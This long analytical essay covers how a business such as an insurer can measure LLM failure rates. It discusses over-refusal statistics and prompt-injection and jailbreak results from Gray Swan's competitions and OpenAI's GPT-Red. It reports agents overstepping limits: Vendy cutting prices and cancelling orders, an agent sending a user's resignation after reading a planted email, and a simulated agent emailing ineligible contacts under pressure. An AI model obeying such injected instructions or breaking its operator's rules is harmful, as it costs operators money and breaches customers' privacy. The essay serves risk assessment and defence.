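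Businesses need failure rates for the whole range of prompts they receive. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a framework that puts Clopper–Pearson bounds on the probability of harm over a distribution of conversations. C3LLM links related prompts in a network, draws conversations from it by several rules, and uses a ChatGPT-based judge to grade the answers. The rules imitate users with different degrees of skill at getting harmful answers, so the results are best grouped with failure rates under attack. An operator could apply the same method to a network built from its own customers' questions, but the usefulness of the bounds would depend on how well the network represented those questions.

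In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Each query has some probability of drawing out a given bad behaviour, and for most queries it is tiny. A million queries will include some that are much more likely to draw it out than any in a test of a few thousand. They found that the largest probabilities in a sample increase in a regular pattern as the sample grows. They fitted that pattern on small samples and used it to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries, which is the difference in scale between a thousand test conversations and a year of the insurer's business.

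Nazeri and colleagues object that such work studies the randomness in the choice of prompt but neglects the randomness in the model's answers, and that it offers no guarantees. The first objection seems slightly unfair to Jones and colleagues, whose basic quantity is the chance that a given query produces the behaviour. The second is fair, because a forecast assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that future queries will resemble the test queries. A forecast is useful for deciding what to investigate further, but it can't replace a bound.

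### Doing the same task right every time

Averages hide whether failures are scattered or concentrated. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k as part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. The agent has a written policy and tools that change a database, and it talks to a customer played by another model. Software then checks whether the database ended up as it should. If a task succeeds with probability $s$ on each try, pass^k is the average over tasks of the chance that $k$ independent tries all succeed:

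$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[s^k\right]$$

With $c$ successes in $n$ tries at a task, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

Suppose two assistants each complete 99% of the insurer's tasks. One has a 1% chance of failing any task, so its pass^8 is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. The other always succeeds on 99 kinds of task and always fails on the hundredth, so its pass^8 is 99%. The second is preferable if the insurer finds the kind of task it fails and stops giving it those tasks. If nobody finds it, every customer with that kind of claim gets the wrong result.

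GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks on average. On the retail tasks, it succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task less than 25% of the time. Newer agents do far better, but a business still can't tell from a high average alone which of the two assistants it has bought. The measure also counts every failure to complete a task, so an agent that politely gives up fails just like one that pays a refund against the policy, even though giving up breaks no safety requirement.

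### Base rates for harmful requests and refusals

A model that refuses more will usually give fewer harmful answers but also turn away more honest customers. Anthropic reports two rates for its models. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests where the answer didn't help with the harm, and the over-refusal rate is the share of sensitive but legitimate requests that the model declined. The requests cover sixteen policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports both rates for the API (the interface other companies' software uses to call the model) with no system prompt, and for claude.ai, its consumer product, with nearly the same system prompt as in production.

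For Opus 5, the harmless rate was 96.34% on the API and 98.54% on claude.ai, and the over-refusal rate was 0.09% on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. Anthropic published the same measures for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026. To illustrate what these rates might mean in practice, suppose that 1,000 of the insurer's million conversations contain a harmful request of the kind Anthropic tested, and that 50,000 touch on a sensitive subject for good reasons, such as an overdose in a medical claim or a break-in method in a burglary claim.

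| Model and configuration | Harmless responses | Over-refusals | Harmful answers a year | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% | 0.09% | 37 | 45 |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% | 15 | 235 |
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0% | 53 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% | 5 | 170 |

With Opus 5, moving from the API configuration to the claude.ai one would prevent 22 harmful answers but add 190 wrongful refusals, or about nine for each harmful answer prevented. The move is worthwhile if the insurer considers a harmful answer at least nine times as bad as turning away a customer with a proper question. The ratio depends heavily on how many conversations contain harmful requests. It would be less than one if 10,000 did, and 86 if 100 did.

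The system prompt may not explain the whole difference between the configurations for Opus 5. Anthropic's API figures for that model combine runs with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it answers, while on claude.ai thinking is always on. Fable 5.1 allows a better comparison because it only runs with thinking on. The gap is larger for this model, whose harmful answers fall from 5.33% on the API to 0.47% on claude.ai. The system prompt therefore probably matters a great deal, although Fable 5.1 is a different model from Opus 5. Neither configuration describes the insurer's assistant, because the insurer would write its own prompt, mostly about claims.

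The measured rates also change when the test changes. In July, Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.51% on claude.ai for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. In September, it reported 99.54% for Fable 5, so the measured failure rate was about a third of July's. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations. Its published margins of error, 0.14 and 0.07 percentage points, cover only chance variation within one version of the test. Comparisons over a longer period are even less reliable. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, reported a harmless rate of 98.76% for Opus 4.1, but those tests were only in English, so Opus 5's lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

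Anthropic deliberately uses a broad definition of harm. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make the injection safer, and the grader marked the answer as a failure. Some drug workers would call it good practice. Many of the other flagged answers also discouraged the user. Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain areas, including illegal drugs and eating disorders, and in requests presented as fiction or a mock-up. An insurer's customers may rarely ask about these subjects or frame requests in these ways.

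These rates leave out some of the insurer's risks. If a customer smells gas and asks whether to photograph the damage first, the request is legitimate, so a dangerous answer would count in neither rate. The rates also don't cover giving refunds outside the policy or revealing another customer's data, and they cover only single exchanges. Opus 5 handled 99.28% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm acceptably on the API, but only 69% of longer conversations on the subject, give or take nine points. The two figures aren't comparable, because in the longer conversations a simulated user follows a script meant to test the model and one bad answer fails the whole conversation, but the 69% figure should still worry a life insurer.

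Anthropic ran these tests without the filters that it uses in production. The filters would catch some harmful answers, but they would also block some honest requests, which the over-refusal rates don't count. At the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new filters were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of these sessions were harmless. When the filters are triggered, an older model answers instead. Five per cent of the insurer's traffic would be 50,000 conversations, but the true number would surely be much smaller, because few conversations about car insurance look like attempts at a cyberattack.

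### The limit on proof by testing

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked whether testing could show that flight-control software was safe enough. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected having separate teams write several versions of the program and multiplying their failure rates, because confirming that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

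The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should expect after a clean run. Suppose that the insurer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every value from zero to one as equally likely. After $n$ conversations without a failure, the chance that the next $n$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1}\approx\frac{1}{2}$$

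A million conversations without a safety failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next million will also have none. An insurer with good reasons for optimism before the test could be more confident, but most of its confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in that thousands of cheap trials can run at once. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Broadwater's trials used about 600 tokens of input and 300 of output, plus another 900 for grading. Three million trials of that length, with Fable 5 as both the tested model and the grader, would cost roughly $100,000. Trials as long as real conversations would cost several times as much, but a large insurer could afford them.

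The insurer would have more trouble finding three million realistic, independent conversations, which is three years of its own traffic. Another model could write them in a week, but any kind of conversation that model never produces would be missing from the test. The system also has to stay the same throughout the count. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 5 in July 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If the insurer changes models, strictly speaking it has to start the count again.

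An ordinary test can show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. This takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which the insurer could draw from two weeks of conversations, and it could repeat the test for each new model. Most operators can't show a rate below one in a million by testing alone. The insurer can also check the code that enforces its $500 ceiling on payments, but for advice about a gas leak it has to work with the bounds that its tests can support.

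## When users or outsiders try to manipulate the model

A failure rate of one in 10,000, measured on two weeks of the insurer's ordinary conversations, applies to customers who aren't trying to make the assistant fail, but some people will try. Manipulation is input that someone chooses because it is likely to cause a failure. That person may be a customer or an outsider who never talks to the assistant.

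An AI agent called Vendy runs a vending machine in one of OpenAI's offices. OpenAI attacked it with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red persuaded Vendy to cut its prices and cancel someone else's order. Vendy also offered to sell an item worth over $100 for 50 cents. OpenAI describes this as a test in which the attacker had incomplete knowledge of the model and the software around it, as most real attackers do.

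### An invented bereavement

Different kinds of manipulation call for different remedies. A user may persuade the model by arguing, pleading or lying. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to talk the model out of its safety behaviour. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions for the model in something it reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and also uses "direct" prompt injection for a user who tries to override the operator's instructions. Counting the direct kind as a jailbreak makes it easier to track who the attacker is.

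Manipulation can succeed even when the model makes no mistake. Suppose a customer falsely tells an insurer's assistant that her father has died and asks for a refund on her travel policy. If the policy allows refunds after a bereavement and the insurer doesn't require proof, the assistant will pay, as would a careful clerk. The lie counts as manipulation because the facts don't meet the policy's terms, so the payment breaks the insurer's requirement. But the model did nothing wrong given the information it had, so more safety training wouldn't help. The insurer would need a check such as asking for a death certificate.

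Now suppose the policy doesn't allow such a refund. The assistant has all the information it needs to decline, so if it pays anyway, the story has influenced its trained behaviour, whether or not the father is really dead. If the customer goes on to argue that the assistant's rules don't apply to her, she has moved from persuasion to a jailbreak, though no single sentence marks the change.

She might also send a forged certificate with a hidden line addressed to the assistant. Although the attacker is then the customer, the attack arrives in a document, so the insurer has to defend against it as it would against a prompt injection. If an honest and careful clerk would have made the same payment given the same information, the insurer needs better evidence from its customers. Otherwise, it has a problem with the model.

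### Why the average stops working

The insurer's overall failure probability weights each kind of conversation by how common it is, but an attacker chooses the weights. Someone who discovers that one kind of input fails far more often than the rest will send only that kind, and the relevant probability becomes

$$p_{\text{attack}}=\max_x\, p(x)$$

over the inputs $x$ that the attacker can find, instead of the average over everybody's inputs.

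A model's failure rate under attack can be far higher than its average on ordinary traffic. For example, a certain style of forged invoice might get a wrongful payment one time in five. No honest repair shop writes invoices like that, so a test on ordinary traffic would never find the style, and the insurer would still measure one failure in 10,000 conversations, or a hundred a year. If a gang then found the style and sent 500 invoices in an afternoon, about a hundred would succeed, doubling the year's failures.

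The gang didn't need to succeed the first time, since a failed attempt may have no consequences, and it could reuse what worked because every copy of the assistant runs on the same weights. Prompt injection makes reuse easier. As Anthropic points out, one hidden instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a target. Wolf and colleagues proved that such inputs exist under certain assumptions, but how hard they are to find is an empirical question.

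Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which can be measured in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of individual attempts that work. The scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works, where each scenario combines a particular agent, its job and a harmful action the attacker wants. The scenario-level rate can be far higher, so a supplier who quotes only the attempt-level rate will usually look much better.

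### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents built on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen, and the participant controlled one piece of the material it read.

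An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final answer. Software checked the action, and a model graded the answer. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same results look much worse when counted by scenario. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final figures, and against Gemini in all 37. They kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate as they made more attempts, so they don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

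The published rates count only attacks that the final answer also hides, so they may understate the risk that matters to an operator. An insurer would want to know that its assistant had paid a fraudster, but it would lose the money whether or not the attack was hidden. About 16% of attempts against Gemini achieved the harmful action, and only about half of those also stayed hidden in the final answer. For the more resistant models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the harmful action occurred 1% to 3% of the time.

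Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers therefore learn little about beating a strong model by practising on a weak one, but once they have beaten the strongest they can attack most of the models on the market. A single template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a business that switches suppliers after an attack may still be vulnerable to the same attacker.

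A model's general capability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks. The correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar scores on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more, and a buyer can't judge those from a leaderboard of general ability.

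The study describes its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much. Although the rates fairly describe how these participants did, they are a poor upper bound on what a determined attacker could do, because they average over every attempt, including clumsy first drafts, and nearly all the participants were human. OpenAI later found, on its own copy of the competition, that GPT-Red could beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

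### Fifteen attempts

Gray Swan also builds a benchmark from these competitions. The version Anthropic reported in July 2026 had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked well across models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other companies' models may have had some.

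If every attempt on Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 38\%$$

The measured figure is about half that. The reason is that some scenarios are much weaker than others. If scenario $s$ gives way with probability $p_s$ on each attempt, and $\bar p$ is the average of those probabilities, then

$$\text{average over } s \text{ of }\left[1-(1-p_s)^k\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

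and the gap grows as the $p_s$ spread out. Once a weak scenario has given way, further attempts on it add nothing to the count, and further attempts on a strong one mostly fail. If six of the 28 scenarios gave way one time in seven and the other 22 never did, the single-attempt rate would be 3.1% and the rate within 15 attempts would be 19%, very close to Sol's results. The real pattern is surely less clean, but it must be lopsided to a similar degree.

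The same calculation works for other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 on an older Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's July results include a test of Opus 5 on coding tasks, with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if all scenarios were equally weak | Measured |
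|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

In the coding test, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all within 13 of the 40 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, roughly 27 scenarios would have had at least one. Successes were even more concentrated in a companion test, in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. When the model reasoned before acting, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

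An operator's risk depends on which scenario its own system resembles. At Opus 5's average rate of 0.2%, and with a $500 ceiling on refunds, a forged invoice would earn the insurer's attacker $1 on average, which hardly justifies the effort. In a weak spot where attacks succeed one time in seven, the same invoice would earn about $71. The insurer can't tell from the published average which of these rates is closer to that of its claims process, so it has to run attacks against its own assistant, with its own documents and tools.

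### Newer models and newer attacks

By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports that its Fable 5.1 did best, with attacks succeeding 0.1% of the time in one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. Most of that rise probably comes from the harder attacks, although Anthropic had also changed its set-up so that an older model answered some requests. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

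OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol, up from 20.0% for Sol on the July version. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% from July with Astra's 8.5% from September would overstate the gap between the two models, because the attacks changed in between.

OpenAI's own tests give lower rates, and they measure attacks through hidden content separately from attacks by users. GPT-Red's attacks through hidden content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. When GPT-Red acted as a user trying to override the operator's instructions, it succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol and 0.01% against Astra. For the insurer, this suggests that invoices and doctors' letters are a more dangerous route than the chat window. However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red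 to train its models, so some of the improvement may be specific to the sorts of attack GPT-Red tends to use. The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is better evidence that the training carries over to other attacks, but it is proportionally a good deal smaller.

OpenAI partly deals with this problem in its jailbreak tests. Half the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of training. In a harder test, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. OpenAI reports these results by the number of attempts the attacker is allowed, and a model given $n$ attempts passes only if it withstands all $n$. This is closer to what an operator needs than an average over attempts, because an attacker may need only one success. Astra improved on its predecessors in this test too.

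Measured jailbreak rates also depend on how successes are judged. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. A panel of five models re-examined every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. This precaution is worthwhile because even rare false positives add up over hundreds of thousands of attempts.

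### An attacker who practises

Gray Swan's benchmark tests models against existing attacks. If a developer trains a model to resist those attacks, its score becomes a poor predictor of how well it will resist new ones. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attackers, who revise their attempts based on earlier ones, easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0% on fixed tests.

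Tests that reuse attacks written against older models also tend to overstate how robust newer models are, because nobody tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic notes that models which took part in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, and it now leaves such models out of its comparisons. This makes the rankings fairer, but the remaining models are still tested on attacks designed for other models. They would lose that advantage if a competent attacker targeted them.

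Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, comes closer to a live opponent. It searches for weaknesses and learns from its results, with some help from people. Shade produced the July coding figures in the table above, where 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, including at least one in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In September, Anthropic reran the test and counted answers from Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a cybersecurity filter flags a request. The success rate for Opus 5 rose to 2.68%, with at least one success in 27 scenarios. Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests. The 2.68% rate is more relevant to customers, because those who pay for Opus 5 will sometimes get an answer from Opus 4.8.

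Gray Swan then trained a stronger Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Without the filters that Anthropic uses specifically against prompt injection, the results were these:

| Model, reasoning before it acts | Successful attempts | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
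| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% because the attacker had improved, not because the scenarios had become harder to defend. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model.

Anthropic considers the test highly permissive, which is partly fair. Shade practised on the same scenarios in which Gray Swan tested it, with 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't usually know the target system and risks detection with every failed attempt. But an insurer's attackers could learn quite a lot about its system. Anybody can buy a policy and talk to the assistant, and a dishonest repair shop could send a slightly different invoice every week. Vendy's attacker also succeeded without full knowledge of its target.

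In the stronger test, however, none of the 2,826 attacks that Fable 5.1 answered itself worked. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests. If the 2,826 attacks had been independent trials, the rule of three would put Fable 5.1's true rate below about 0.1%. But they came from at most 40 scenarios, so they weren't independent, and a filter had already diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. Gray Swan trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. If it did the same with the stronger version, Shade wasn't trained to exploit Fable 5.1's particular weaknesses. The result is still impressive, and it would be worth running a test in which the attacker can practise on Fable 5.1 directly.

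### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

Some security specialists think that no amount of improvement will make models immune to manipulation. David C argues this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written website passes them to its database, which runs them. These attacks are now rare because programmers learned to send commands and customer data separately, so that the database never runs the data as commands.

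David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no equivalent remedy because they receive everything as one stream of text. Training a model to give priority to the operator's text, or marking the rest as untrusted, imposes a distinction that the technology doesn't contain. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Ordinary programs with this flaw can be repaired, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, in his view, it can't be, so organisations have to manage the remaining risk.

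OpenAI took a similar position the same month in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes its work on the agent in its web browser. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one internal demonstration, an agent meant to draft an out-of-office reply read a planted email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

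Seven months later, The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article explains that the 0% attack success rate behind the headline held only with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. The models themselves have also improved. On the original Shade coding test in July, attacks succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. One technique that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time against Sol.

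These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest. David C's argument is about guarantees, so it applies equally to a model that obeys one hidden instruction in ten and to one that obeys one in a billion. It gives no reason to expect that rates will stay high, and he recommends several ways of reducing them. It also applies only to models that receive instructions and data in one stream. The falling rates show that training can defeat most known attacks, but they can't show that the next attacker will fail. The stronger Shade is fairly direct evidence that the next attacker may succeed. The evidence so far supports both David C's view of what an operator can assume and the optimists' view that the attacks are becoming much harder to carry out.

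OpenAI's comparison with scams helps in deciding how to respond. Banks have never eliminated fraud, but they stay in business because most frauds cost a limited sum that they can absorb or recover. The insurer could treat a manipulated $500 refund the same way, as long as it notices when one success turns into several hundred. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so keeping records of failed attempts would improve the insurer's chances of noticing. But the insurer can't recover a customer's medical history once a stranger has it. For such cases, David C advises assuming that an attacker could one day use every tool the model has, and considering not using a language model at all if that would be intolerable.

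## When honest users and operators make mistakes

Most of the insurer's customers aren't trying to cheat it, but some will type the wrong policy number, and whoever wrote the system prompt may have left something out. User error is input that leads to a failure nobody intended. The failure rate is again an average over what people send, including their mistakes, because no attacker is choosing the inputs.

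| Error | Example at the insurer | What would prevent the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A customer swaps two digits and gives a stranger's policy number | Comparing the name on the policy with the customer's |
| Omission | A customer reports a smell of gas but doesn't mention that she is still indoors | Asking where she is |
| Mistaken belief | An employee asks the assistant to cancel 200 policies, thinking that he is working in a test copy | Checking which system the policies are in |
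| Operator error | The system prompt says "help customers with claims" and sets no limit on refunds | Asking for the limit, or not paying without one |

Operators' slips and omissions have wider effects than customers' mistakes, because a line missing from the system prompt affects every conversation, while a customer's typing error affects only one. Giving an agent more permissions than it needs is also an operator error. It may do no harm for months, but it increases the damage that any other mistake can do.

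Refusal training does little to prevent harm from these mistakes, because the requests look legitimate. The assistant has to notice that something is missing or doesn't fit, and then ask or stop. Suppose it handles a million conversations a year, and one in 200 contains a mistake that could cause a safety failure. To keep the resulting failures down to 100, it has to catch 98% of those 5,000 mistakes. It can't question everybody, because asking even one in twenty of the other customers a needless question would delay about 50,000 people a year.

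### Noticing what is missing

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models struggle with omissions because learning to continue a text gives them little practice at noticing what isn't in it. This is plausible but not conclusive, since post-training could reward a model for asking questions.

The available tests suggest that models still ask for missing information too rarely. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations in which the patient's information arrives in stages. At each stage, the model had to respond with the right next step. When that step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so, even with a guiding prompt. The models often recommended medical care too early instead. An unnecessary appointment is usually a safer mistake for a patient than staying at home, but an agent that makes a payment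 or deletes data before asking is not erring on the side of caution.

People also forget attachments. A student at Carnegie Mellon University asked popular models to describe a medical image but left the image out. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, the models invented a diagnosis from the patient's age, gender and race 18% of the time instead of asking for the image. The insurer would want to know what its assistant does when a customer writes "invoice attached" but attaches nothing.

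Mistaken beliefs cause similar trouble. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes a study in which each fictional patient's case contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. The chatbots routinely explained the made-up detail with confidence. They did this much less when the prompt included a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. An operator can add such a line in a minute, but its effect depends on how well the model has been trained to follow it.

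### Typing errors and dramatic wording

The way a customer writes can change the advice a model gives, even when the message contains every relevant fact. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) took 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit and altered the text in nine ways, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters or more colourful wording, without changing the medical facts. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have something like a laboratory test.

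A model's answers vary from draw to draw anyway, so the researchers measured how much more often the advice changed than when they simply asked again. These are the results for the question of whether the patient should manage at home, in percentage points above that baseline:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
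| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Average of all changes | 7.3 | 4.1 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the paper, that range covers advice that changed in either direction. Switches towards self-managing were about 4.6 percentage points more common than in the baseline.

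Overall accuracy on these cases hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that figure would have missed the patients who wrongly got less care. In a separate experiment with simulated conversations, typing errors reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. The failures might also be concentrated in particular groups of customers. Gourabathina and colleagues chose typing errors and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little experience of computers.

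The study has some weaknesses. A small Llama model both wrote the colourful versions and labelled the answers, and the researchers had clinicians' verdicts for only some of the cases. A doctor might also respond differently to a dramatic message, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only gender cues or style differed. The four models are old, so the exact percentages are out of date, but *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) still reports that strong models change their recommendations because of clinically irrelevant variation in patients' text.

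### A trial with 1,298 people

Real users also decide what to tell a model and what to do with its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain in late summer and autumn 2024. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

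When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at identifying conditions, with the control group's odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times as high.

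A customer can come away with the wrong answer even when the assistant's reply includes the right one. Many patients left out symptoms, but that doesn't explain the whole drop of roughly 60 points from the models' own score. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations. About 26 points of the drop therefore arose before the model named a relevant condition, and about 34 arose afterwards, when people had to pick out the right suggestion and act on it. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

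Some of the inconsistency came from the models. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on the different scenarios didn't predict which ones real people would find hard. Even a million simulated conversations could therefore give the insurer a precise but wrong estimate of how often its assistant would fail real customers.

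The participants were healthy people working from a script, which may have made them more or less forthcoming than someone in pain. Current models are also much stronger than those of 2024 and may draw out more information, but the results of Hua and colleagues are a reason to measure whether they do.

### A vague instruction and an impatient manager

Operators leave things out as well. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contacts and an agent, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that had to email quarterly results to clients. Only 14 contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. One version of the system prompt stated these conditions in a sentence, while the other stated only that the agent helped with client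 communications and quarterly reporting.

A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people. The manager never told the agent to ignore a condition, but if the agent asked how far to widen the search, the manager told it to use its judgement.

With the conditions in the prompt, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. Without them, it did so in 13 of 15. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 400 experiments. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 206 were ineligible and 131 had no valid record of consent. In Hong Kong, using personal data for marketing without consent can carry up to three years in prison. (The paper's abstract gives 2 breaches in 15 for the clear prompt, but that figure comes from a milder test with three complaints.)

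The clear prompt was far from a complete defence. Under pressure, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs and emailed them in four. Each email was accurate and well written, so staff who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Which condition the agent dropped depended on the firm's records, so two firms with the same model and prompt could break different laws. With one set of records, the agent ignored investor status but followed the consent rule. With another, where ignoring investor status would have added only 11 people, it ignored consent in every run.

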